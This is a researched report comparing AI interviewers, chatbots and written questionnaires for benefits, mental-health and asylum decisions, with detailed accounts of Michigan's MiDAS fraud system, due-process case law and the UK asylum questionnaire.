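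People spoke for an average of 11.3 minutes to the human interviewers, 8.1 minutes to the AI and 4.3 minutes in reply to the fixed questions. When asked about replacing windows or doors, they covered an average of 7.3 of the researchers' nine themes with the AI, 6.1 with the human interviewers and 5.9 with the fixed question. The fixed question listed points to cover, including what had prompted the purchase, who was involved and how the person had narrowed down the options, but people still left some out. The AI interviews still covered more themes than the fixed questions after the researchers allowed for the length of the answers.

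This result is the most useful one here for someone designing a benefits or housing interview, because people tend to answer only some parts of a long question. But a fixed questionnaire could also ask about each theme separately, and the experiment did not test one that did, so some of the AI's advantage may come from asking one thing at a time.

People enjoyed the AI interview about as much as the fixed questions. In the recordings, they sounded more positive and energetic when they talked to a human.

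Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a much smaller model, which they ran on their own equipment to keep the interviews private. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview about asking for academic help, with either the AI or a trained but non-expert human interviewer. The median interview lasted about half an hour in both groups, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers 14, partly because the AI took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. Students wrote about 65% more in total to the AI, although their individual answers to the human interviewers were longer, at 150 characters compared with 112. With so few students, the difference in answer length could be due to chance.

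Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the AI interviews scored 3.6 and the human ones 3.8. The study was too small to show that the two are equally good, and the data are consistent with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Five students, all interviewed by the AI, used a button to skip questions a total of 22 times. On the first day the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long, unrelated passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. That is reasonable in a study of what a working system can do, but an applicant who made a claim on the first day of a real system would have no such remedy.

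AI interviewers that work by voice can also mishear answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on these interviewers. Three of its four authors work at VKL Research and co-wrote one of the main field studies it relies on, but they are frank about the weaknesses. Good speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong in general, but the average is nearer 11% when transcribing live, and strong accents can make it worse. Researchers can correct the transcript from a recording later, but by then the AI has already chosen its next question based on the misheard words.

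Most of these systems transcribe speech before the AI model processes it, so the model gets no information about tone of voice. Deng's interviewer from 2026 still worked this way. It would receive the same text from a claimant who says "I'm managing" in tears as from one who says it cheerfully. The quality of the follow-up questions also varied. Tirumala and colleagues cite experiments in which AI probes produced deeper answers, but also one by Kuric and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 drew out less detailed feedback than follow-up questions written in advance. All these findings concern systems from 2025 or earlier, and some of the weaknesses may already be smaller.

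### Whether the longer answers were more accurate

None of these experiments checked whether people's answers were true. The NORC researchers measured how accurately the AI coded the answers, so if a receptionist had called herself an architect, putting her under architecture would have counted as correct. Guven and colleagues measured whether answers were specific and on topic, and an invented answer can be both.

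Deng and colleagues came closest to testing the information itself. They used each person's interview and other details to build a "digital twin", an AI model meant to answer new questions as that person would, and compared the twin's ratings of some adverts with the person's own. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, twins based on AI interviews scored 0.743, twins based on the fixed questions scored 0.742, and twins based on demographic details alone scored about 0.73. The AI's follow-up questions had produced over 50% more words, but these did not improve the predictions.

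The extra words could still be useful for a decision. The interviews never mentioned the adverts, whereas a housing officer would ask about the facts the decision depends on. One additional detail could settle the case even if the rest of the answer added nothing.

The best evidence that a flexible interview makes answers more accurate still comes from Conrad and Schober's laboratory studies, where human interviewers explained what the questions meant. The AI probes in the NORC experiment mainly asked people to say more. If the babysitter who works for several families said more, she might well mention them, and an official could then apply the rule for counting jobs. But if she said yes to having two jobs and the AI asked her to confirm this, she would probably just say yes again.

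### A chatbot in place of a referral form

People in England with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's psychological treatment programme. Many services take these referrals through a web form, but some use a chatbot called Limbic Access, described in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot first checks eligibility, mainly by age and address, and collects contact and demographic details. It then offers further questions about the person's symptoms, and about 97% of people answer them. The questions include standard depression and anxiety questionnaires and a space for people to describe the problem in their own words.

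*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes a chatbot that patients answer with buttons and checkboxes as well as free text, so much of it is a structured form inside a conversation. The software uses its estimate of the patient's likely diagnosis to guide the questions. It passes a summary to a clinician, who assesses the patient.

Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that used web forms. They looked at about 129,400 patients referred in the three months before and the three months after the launch. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, gives the changes in referrals by group.

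| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Services with web forms |
|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

Total referrals with the chatbot rose from 30,690 to 36,070, an increase of 17.5% rather than 15%. The lower figure may come from dividing the increase by the later total. Non-binary patients are a small group, so relatively few extra referrals could produce the large percentage increase. Waiting times did not change significantly compared with the other services.

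The services were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot, so those that adopted it may also have been making other efforts to reach patients. The chatbot may have helped because people liked not having to talk to a human, which patients from gender minorities mentioned more often than others in their feedback. It may also just have been easier to fill in. NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals* describes it as a replacement for a longer, static form. In a separate randomised study by Habicht's team, participants preferred the chatbot to both a web form and an interactive chatbot without AI, but they were only imagining that they needed therapy.

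Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, has a commercial interest in the study's result. Its *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* describes the study as the work of its own team. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technology, puts the price at £4.20 to £6.59 per referral made through the chatbot, so Limbic earns more when referrals go up.

Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomes the results but warns that online referral still misses many of the people in greatest need. These include people with severe symptoms and people without the means or skills to use the internet, Wigmore reports in *Self-referrals to psychological therapies increased by an AI chatbot*.

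More referrals do not mean that the information in them is more accurate. The 2023 study by Rollwage and colleagues, some of whom developed and sell the chatbot, comes closer to testing accuracy. They used records of 64,862 patients, a third of whom had come through the chatbot, to compare how often services later moved patients to more or less intensive treatment. Services moved the chatbot patients less often, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians had assessed them more accurately at the start.

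This evidence is only indirect, because services also change a patient's treatment when the patient gets better or worse. The patients chose how to refer themselves, and the researchers had no demographic information about those who did not use the chatbot. The provider also used the chatbot's information to schedule longer assessments for people with more severe symptoms. That may have improved the decisions even if people described their symptoms no more accurately to the chatbot than they would have on a form.

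*Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), from the advisory body NICE, recommended letting services use the chatbot while researchers gather more evidence. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were already using it. Most of the evidence so far had come from services' routine records or from companies. NICE's list of the evidence it still needs starts with the quality of the information collected.

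## Michigan's unemployment fraud questionnaire and the right to a hearing

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let software decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), sent each suspect a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the person chose a particular option, or if no reply arrived, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency looking at the case.

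MiDAS was simple compared with today's AI. It followed if-then rules, known as logic trees, that the agency had written. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. A current AI model could interpret a claimant's explanation much better, but that would not help if the system's designers had not provided a way for the explanation to affect the result.

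### From a mismatch to a debt

Fraud cases usually began when a former employer objected to someone's claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and the wages employers had reported. Employers reported wages as quarterly totals, which MiDAS spread evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter. Judge Alice Batchelder gives the example of an imaginary claimant, Mary Doe, in her partial dissent in the federal appeal *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). Doe draws benefits in January, then finds work and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats this as $100 a week from the start of January, so she seems to have been working and claiming at the same time.

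MiDAS then sent out the questionnaire. It emailed people who had opted for electronic contact, telling them to check their online account, and mailed a letter to everyone else at their last address on file. Lawson says people had ten days to reply online and 14 to reply on paper, but the form, as Batchelder quotes it, required the reply to reach the agency within ten days of the mailing date.

Once a reply arrived or the time ran out, MiDAS applied the logic trees, usually at night. If the result was fraud, it issued three notices covering the reason for the overpayment, the fraud finding and the amount due. The first two had the same title and form number but different contents. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

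The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had received $7,095 in benefits that the agency said she was not entitled to, and her penalty was $28,380. A finding of fraud requires intent to deceive, but according to Lawson, MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

### The questionnaire

The form had two questions. The first was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and MiDAS ignored answers of "no". The second was "Why did you believe you were entitled to benefits?" Batchelder describes what each answer to this second question led to.

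| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| I needed the money | Fraud |
| I had not yet been paid when I reported | Overpayment by mistake |
| I reported my pay after deductions, not before | Overpayment by mistake |
| I did not understand how to report my earnings or why I left the job | Overpayment by mistake |
| I thought my employer reported my earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| Someone else reported for me | Fraud |
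| Someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| Other | Case left the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

Batchelder observes that the options answer a different question from the one asked, namely why the claimant had understated her income. No option let an eligible claimant say that she was eligible. The official who ran the MiDAS project testified that the agency presumed an overpayment, and probably fraud, before it sent the letter.

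A claimant who reported everything correctly could get this form a year later and think the second question is about why she applied for benefits. She had lost her job and needed the money, so she would choose the first option. MiDAS would record that as her reason for deceiving the agency and make a finding of fraud, even though she had just answered "no" to the question about intentional deception. A few cognitive interviews would very probably have exposed this comprehension failure, because almost any unemployed person could honestly choose an answer that MiDAS treats as a confession.

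The form had a small blank space for an explanation, though people sometimes describe it as having none, and a paragraph below it invited claimants to send a statement and evidence. But unless a claimant chose "Other", the decision followed from the selected option alone, and nobody considered what she had written. This was arguably worse than having no space, because she could reasonably believe that she had explained herself.

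CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had suggested that the agency change the previous questionnaire's title to make clear that it was about fraud, say in bold that the employer's information pointed to an overpayment, and state how much money was at stake. It also suggested having an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. But it urged the agency to cut the number of answers that led to a finding of an innocent mistake, and to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. Lawson found that the new form had none of the clearer wording and that the agency had designed the form's answer options so that MiDAS could process them easily.

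The form said that the agency would decide on the "available information" if no reply came, and it listed penalties for intentional false statements, but it did not say that failing to reply would itself count as fraud. In court, the state's officials pointed out that the people suing had found nothing confusing about the forms. Lawson responded that the claimants had understood the words but not why the agency suspected them (*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, second opinion, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021). A tester who only asked people to put the questions in their own words could miss the same problem.

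The questionnaire still offered "I needed the money" as an answer long after the agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, cites court records and legislative testimony showing that in March 2020 a claimant who chose that answer could still be accused of fraud.

### Silence as an answer

That option is the best-known detail of the case, but the rule about silence probably did more harm. According to Batchelder, the US Department of Labor found that most automatic fraud findings came from people not replying. None of the four claimants whose cases reached the appeals court in 2023 had answered the questionnaire.

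MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so many of the people it flagged had long since gone back to work and stopped receiving benefits. They got a form headed "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification", which did not contain the word "fraud". Those who had chosen electronic contact had to log in to an account they no longer needed to see the form.

*Unemployed and Under Attack* (Northern Express, 2016) describes a hearing at which Mark Risk, a lawyer who represented claimants, asked an agency caseworker why anyone would still check such an account. She replied that a rule required it. Risk then asked why the agency had mailed the later demand for payment. She answered that people were not looking at their accounts.

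Letters often failed to reach people as well. The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where, as far as she could remember, she no longer lived. A notice sent there two weeks later came back undelivered. In December 2014 she called the agency and gave it a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but about two weeks later it sent a fraud finding to the new address. She appealed late and won in 2017.

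Some people probably did see the form. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted deleting emails from the agency because she was no longer claiming benefits. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires under the older paper system. When two more arrived two weeks later, he thought they were duplicates and didn't answer them. Two years later, the agency made four fraud findings against him, all of which it eventually reversed.

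MiDAS recorded a failure to reply as an intention to deceive. Some people who don't reply may have something to hide, but others may have moved, thought the letter unimportant or believed they had already answered. A survey researcher would record a missing answer and perhaps try again by telephone.

### A fortnight's pay divided by two

In 2013, Theresa Martin of Kewadin worked part-time and drew unemployment benefits to top up her pay. She had to report her earnings every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and their figures did not match.

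Suppose she earned $100 one week and $200 the next. She would have reported $150 for each. Her total for the fortnight was correct, but the comparison makes it look as if she hid $50 in the second week. It also shows her overstating her income by $50 in the first week, which someone trying to cheat would have no reason to do.

The agency asked for weekly earnings, meaning pay for work done in that week. Martin apparently took this to mean her usual pay per week, which is how many people would describe their income. She was paid fortnightly, so she halved the amount. The agency had two numbers that disagreed and, without this context, decided that she had committed fraud. Asking "How did you work out this figure?" would have supplied the context. So might a better original question, such as how many hours she had worked since Sunday and at what rate.

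Northern Express does not say whether Martin ever saw the questionnaire. If she had seen it and chosen the option about not understanding how to report her earnings, MiDAS should have treated the mismatch as a mistake. She learned of the case from a bill for almost $9,000, though she had received about $2,000 in benefits. Frightened, she paid some of it, and the state took her income tax refund. She did not find out what she was accused of until the end of the case, a year and a half later. An administrative law judge dismissed the charges almost immediately, and she then had to telephone every day to get $5,200 back.

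The agency had been averaging wages too, over 13 weeks instead of two. It found that Khadija Cole, another of the people who sued, had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. Such regular earnings suggest that MiDAS had divided a quarterly total. The agency demanded $4,706 from her, or $362 for each of 13 weeks, plus a penalty of $18,824.

Cole and another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, later signed court settlements admitting fraud, although Mendyk maintained in her evidence that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake. Both were going through bankruptcy at the time, so the admissions are hard to interpret.

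### How many findings were wrong

The most widely quoted figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, comes from the agency's first review, which covered cases the computer had decided by itself. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings it reviewed and upheld the other 1,462. A second review covered cases that MiDAS had flagged but that had some staff involvement. The agency gave halfway results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

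| Cases | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Second review at halfway: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final total: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final total: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final total: all cases without an appeal | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

The 93% and 85% figures describe different sets of cases. If the final total includes the whole first review, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other 17,768 computer decisions. The agency did not explain why it counted so many more cases as decided by computer than it had before. Adding the 4,955 cases that people had appealed brings the overall total to 67,739, one fewer than the number of fraud findings in the state's court evidence. Those 67,740 findings involved 49,910 people.

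In most of the second review's reversals, the agency concluded that claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. This supports the criticism that a wage record cannot show intent. It also means that comparing records was better at finding overpayments than the 93% figure suggests.

At the halfway point of the second review, 72% of the reversals involved findings that had depended on averaging quarterly wages, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of the people it cleared may have been guilty. In another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,030 cases, staff reached the claimant and got information the agency had not had before. In 7.5%, or about 515 cases, the information was already in the file but had arrived after the original decision.

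The agency also made mistakes when staff were involved, later reversing 44% of the findings in cases it had referred to investigators. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Lawson found that employees who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS. A person who applies a rule that silence means fraud will make the same mistake as the computer.

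### Settlements and court rulings

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood, and described the terms in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It agreed to mail fraud findings as well as email them, collect wage records that could be matched to particular weeks, revise its forms, and hold off collecting money while an appeal was pending. By August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million.

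Another group of claimants sued the state for damages in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people are sharing the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt Law, which represented the claimants. Many thousands more had their fraud findings reversed.

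The federal case brought by Cahoo and others was less successful. In 2021 Lawson ruled that the questionnaire fell far short of the notice that the US Constitution requires, and that two of the agency's supervisors could be sued over it. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to reverse the ruling on the supervisors. Officials in the United States are immune from such claims unless they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established, and the majority found no earlier case close enough to this one. MiDAS had not cut off current payments to any of the four remaining claimants, and the agency had sent them notices and offered them several levels of appeal months or years before it took any money.

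The majority did not decide whether the questionnaire was constitutional, and it did not defend MiDAS. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings of fraud that depend on a claimant's intent.

Bankruptcy judges also had to consider this process, because the agency argued that its fraud findings were final and that people therefore could not use bankruptcy to clear the debts. The lawyer Andrew Gerdes describes the results in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (2016). In one case the judge refused to treat the finding as settling the facts, noting that there had been no hearing, that nobody had identified the examiner, and that nothing showed whether the examiner had considered the claimant's answers.

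### When written answers are enough

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has counted some welfare benefits as property for this purpose. In two decisions from the 1970s, the Court considered whether people can make their case adequately in writing.

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), New York City had let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a hearing in person only afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that the city must hold the hearing before stopping payments, give recipients notice of its reasons, and let them speak and question hostile witnesses. The Court reasoned that many recipients could neither write well enough to make their case nor find anyone to help them. In person, they could also adapt what they said to the points that seemed to matter to the official.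 And the Court thought written statements were a very poor basis for deciding whether someone was telling the truth.

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), by contrast, the Court held that a hearing after benefits stopped was enough. George Eldridge received disability benefits, and in 1972 he reported on a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to tell him that it had provisionally concluded he was no longer disabled, and why. He disputed this in writing, but his payments stopped.

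The Court stressed that the questionnaire set out in detail what information mattered. Recipients could get help with it from a local office, see the evidence in their file and respond before the decision became final. Most importantly, the key facts usually came from doctors, who are used to reporting them in writing. The Court also reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after the payments stopped.

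Courts now use the three-factor test from Eldridge to decide how much process a person is due. The first factor is how much the person stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk. Courts weigh these against the third factor, the government's interest, which includes the cost of the extra safeguard.

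Claimants under MiDAS stood to lose a great deal. Batchelder reports that most of the agency's recovery actions were for more than $10,000, and three of the four claimants in her case went bankrupt. Unemployment benefits, like disability benefits, do not depend on need, and the four claimants had already stopped receiving them, so the concern in Goldberg about people losing the means to live does not fully apply. But the claimants faced a penalty of four times what they had received and an official finding that they were dishonest, and Eldridge faced neither.

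The risk of a mistake was very high. In Eldridge, the Court was wary of judging a procedure by its reversal rate. Rates in the disability programme ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Michigan's figures are better evidence because the agency reviewed tens of thousands of findings that nobody had appealed. Also, a doctor can report on a medical condition, but no doctor or employer could tell the agency whether Martin had meant to deceive it. Only Martin could, and Martin had no effective way to do so.

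As for the government's interest, Michigan was entitled to recover its many overpayments, and oral hearings in all 67,740 cases would have been slow and expensive. But Lawson concluded that adding a basic reason for the agency's suspicion to a pre-written form would cost little. The questionnaire could have told Martin which weeks were in dispute, given both figures and asked her to explain the difference. Paying staff to read her answer would have added to the cost, but it would still have been much cheaper than a hearing.

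The state's best argument is that claimants could appeal before they lost any money. The Sixth Circuit majority relied on this, and the Court in Eldridge also gave weight to a later hearing. But an appeal is of little use to someone who does not know about the finding. The notices included a telephone number, but according to Batchelder, a state audit found that the agency had left over 90% of calls to that number unanswered. On these facts, the MiDAS questionnaire probably fails the Eldridge test, although no appeals court has ruled on this.

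Forms may still be inadequate for some disability claims despite Eldridge, and adequate for some poor people despite Goldberg. A written question works best when documents can largely settle the answer and the person knows what the official suspects. An AI that asks follow-up questions could offer some of the flexibility the Court valued in oral presentations, since the claimant could respond to whatever the AI treated as important. It would not replace a hearing unless the claimant could also challenge the AI's account of the case before someone with the power to change the decision.

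### Rights to be heard in current law

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban ensures that a person is involved, but it does not by itself improve the questions. "I needed the money" remained on the questionnaire until at least 2020.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises them. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law instead. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article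 22(3) does not directly specify them.

These rules may still apply if an agency adds an official who simply accepts the computer's result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency whose staff mechanically applied a logic tree could face a similar argument.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists decisions about public benefits among its high-risk uses. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a separate right to give their side beforehand. MiDAS might not have qualified as AI under the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November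 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so anyone designing a system needs to check the current text of both laws.

In the United States, these rights vary by state. Under California's privacy regulations, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use. A business must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. People who appeal must be able to submit supporting information. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state unemployment agency.

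Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, expressly covered "consequential decisions". It gave people who received an unfavourable decision a statement of the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so the 2024 wording may not reflect current law. The right to correct data would have done little for Theresa Martin, because her employer's weekly figures were accurate. She needed a chance to explain how she had arrived at her own figures.

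## The British asylum questionnaire and AI summaries of interviews

In February 2023, the British government began granting asylum to some people based on a form alone. Normally an official from the Home Office, the interior ministry, interviews each applicant about why they fled. But 166,300 people were waiting for a decision at the end of 2022, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised to clear the 92,601 oldest claims within a year. Natalie Hodgson, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, evaluated the first six months of the new process.

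The questionnaire covered adults from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen, and later some from Sudan. The Home Office was already granting over 95% of claims from the first five countries, so interviews rarely changed the result. If the written answers were good enough, an official could now grant protection without an interview.

### Forty-two questions and one box

The form had over 50 questions. Applicants had 20 working days to answer them in English, and the Home Office warned that it might treat the claim as withdrawn if they missed the deadline. After questions about family, past addresses and criminal record, the form had a single space for the asylum claim itself. Five pages of instructions listed 42 questions to guide what applicants wrote there.

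An adviser told Hodgson that applicants mainly had to prove their identity and nationality, and that the form did not make this clear. For countries whose citizens nearly always get asylum, most of the decision is made once the official accepts where the person comes from. A man from Eritrea who did not know this might write two pages about his journey and one line about the town where he grew up. He would have understood the words but not what the Home Office needed, much as Michigan's claimants understood their questionnaire but not why the agency suspected them. David Neal, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that the Home Office later added questions to establish nationality better.

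Hodgson cites a newspaper report that applicants returned 75% of forms on time but completed only 10% properly. She preferred the questionnaire the Home Office introduced for Iraqis and Iranians in May 2023. It had direct questions, such as whether the person had ever been called up for military service, and listed twelve reasons for fearing return, plus "other". She had no figures to show that people completed it better, but they at least didn't have to guess which facts mattered.

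A lawyer could have told applicants what to include, but legal aid lawyers were scarce. One charity worker said that almost nobody in her city was taking new cases, so the charity paid for clients to travel to other cities until the lawyers there ran out of capacity too. Some people sent off the form alone, against her advice, because they were afraid of missing the deadline. Hodgson interviewed no applicants, only this charity worker and three legal advisers. Her other evidence came largely from organisations that had criticised the policy. Her evidence shows convincingly that these problems occurred, but not how often.

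### Answering in a second language

The charity worker said many of her clients spoke some English but not enough to describe something so complicated. In its letter, the Home Office suggested using online translation tools or asking a friend who knew English, provided the friend gave no immigration advice. Giving such advice without authorisation is a criminal offence in Britain. The regulator allowed unregulated helpers to assist with language, but 180 people and organisations warned in an open letter that discussing which facts are relevant to a question almost always counts as advice.

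A friend could translate the word "persecution" but might break the law by explaining whether a beating at a checkpoint counts as it. The rule protects applicants from bad advisers, but it also discourages the kind of explanation that made answers more accurate in Conrad and Schober's experiments. The charity decided that even translating people's own words was too risky.

Hodgson cites two 2021 studies of Google Translate. Its accuracy ranged from 38% to 90% on instructions for taking medicines, and from 55% to 94% on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. AI models now translate far better, so these figures are a poor guide to what an applicant could use today.

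Even a perfect translator can face terms that have no exact equivalent. The Afghan year 1400, for example, ran from March 2021 to March 2022. Suppose an Afghan man remembers that armed men took his brother away in 1400, and writes 2021 on the form. At a later interview he says "1400", and the interpreter converts it to 2022. His file now contains two different years, although he gave the same honest answer both times.

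### Why honest accounts change

Officials often decide asylum claims by judging whether they believe the applicant, and Home Office guidance treats consistency as one sign of credibility. Every applicant had already been through a short screening interview, and some had also submitted a written statement or an earlier questionnaire, so the new form gave officials another account to compare. At first the Home Office refused to let lawyers attach earlier statements in place of fresh answers, but it later relented. One lawyer told Hodgson that clients found it distressing to describe torture again and again.

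Robert Jenrick (2023), then immigration minister, said in reply to the open letter that officials distinguish minor translation errors from "core discrepancies" that affect credibility. This distinction is sensible, but research on memory suggests that honest people's accounts change for many reasons besides translation.

For *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), the psychologists Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England twice, asking each about one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had no obvious reason to lie. Their accounts still commonly differed between the two interviews, more often in peripheral details than in central ones. Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies became more numerous as the time between interviews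 increased. Making traumatised asylum seekers wait years between interviews is therefore likely to lead more of them to contradict themselves.

Soldiers' memories change too. In *Consistency of Memory for Combat-Related Traumatic Events in Veterans of Operation Desert Storm*, Southwick and colleagues (1997) gave 59 American reservists the same 19-item questionnaire one month and two years after they came home from the Gulf War. The second time, 88% changed at least one answer and 61% changed two or more.

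A discrepancy is evidence of lying only to the extent that it is more common among liars than among honest people. If 88% of honest people change something in their accounts, then even if every liar does, liars are only 1.14 times as likely to do so. Suppose 95 of 100 applicants are honest and five are lying. About 84 of the honest applicants and all five liars will have discrepancies in their files. An official who finds one should lower their estimate of the chance that the applicant is honest from 95% to about 94%. Some liars rehearse their stories and stay consistent, which would make a discrepancy even weaker evidence.

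The 88% figure comes from a long questionnaire repeated after two years, and it counts any change. Far fewer honest people would contradict themselves about which country they grew up in, so that discrepancy is stronger evidence of dishonesty. Jenrick's distinction would work well here if officials and applicants agreed about which details are central. An official may consider a date central because it can be checked against reports of fighting, even if it seemed peripheral to the applicant who was being beaten that day.

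People also leave things out. For *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews* (2007), Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin interviewed 27 refugees and asylum seekers in Britain. Those who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information to officials than those who had suffered other violence. They also scored higher on shame and were more likely to feel detached during the interview. A woman whose male cousin translates her form may well not mention a rape. If she tells a lawyer a year later, an official could wrongly think she invented it to strengthen a weak claim.

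This gives the official a reason to ask about an inconsistency, without suggesting an explanation, before drawing a conclusion. The account may still be false. The Afghan man could explain the two dates in a sentence, but only if someone tells him that they conflict.

### Grants, withdrawals and missing figures

The government's strongest defence of the questionnaire was Jenrick's promise that the Home Office would not refuse anyone on the basis of the form alone, though it could grant asylum that way. If the answers were insufficient, an official would invite the person to an interview, with narrow exceptions such as medical reasons. This is a good safeguard that Michigan's questionnaire lacked.

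The results mostly support his view. By 27 October 2023, according to Neal, the Home Office had granted protection in 13,211 of the 15,650 eligible claims (84%) and refused 128. Another 1,191 people were still waiting.

But the Home Office had also recorded 809 claims as withdrawn, over six times as many as it had refused. As in Michigan, not replying was riskier than giving a bad answer. Guidance from August 2023 required officials to send reminders and check the address, then treat the claim as withdrawn if they still got no response. Some of these claimants had probably left the country or changed their minds, but others may never have received the form. Lawyers told Neal's inspectors about a Libyan who had not received it, even though he was living in accommodation provided by the Home Office. He learned of the withdrawal from a letter stopping his financial support. Jenrick had said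 that nobody would lose a claim in this way, and that the Home Office would reinstate claims it had withdrawn by mistake.

Hodgson found that withdrawals among the five nationalities rose from 74 in the last quarter of 2022 to 289 in the second quarter of 2023, but cautioned that she could not tell how many were due to the questionnaire. It probably caused few of them, because the Home Office did not start withdrawing claims over unreturned forms until August 2023.

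She had asked the Home Office how many people had received the form and how many of them it had accepted, refused or recorded as withdrawn. It replied that it would have to look through every case to find out. A few weeks later it gave the inspectors the totals above, but not the number of people who had needed a short interview about their nationality. Without that number, nobody could work out how often the form was enough by itself, as it was meant to be. Some of the totals are also questionable. They show a lawyer for only 1.45% of the people granted protection, whereas Jenrick had said that most people who received the form had a lawyer.

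### Questionnaires and interviews in 2026

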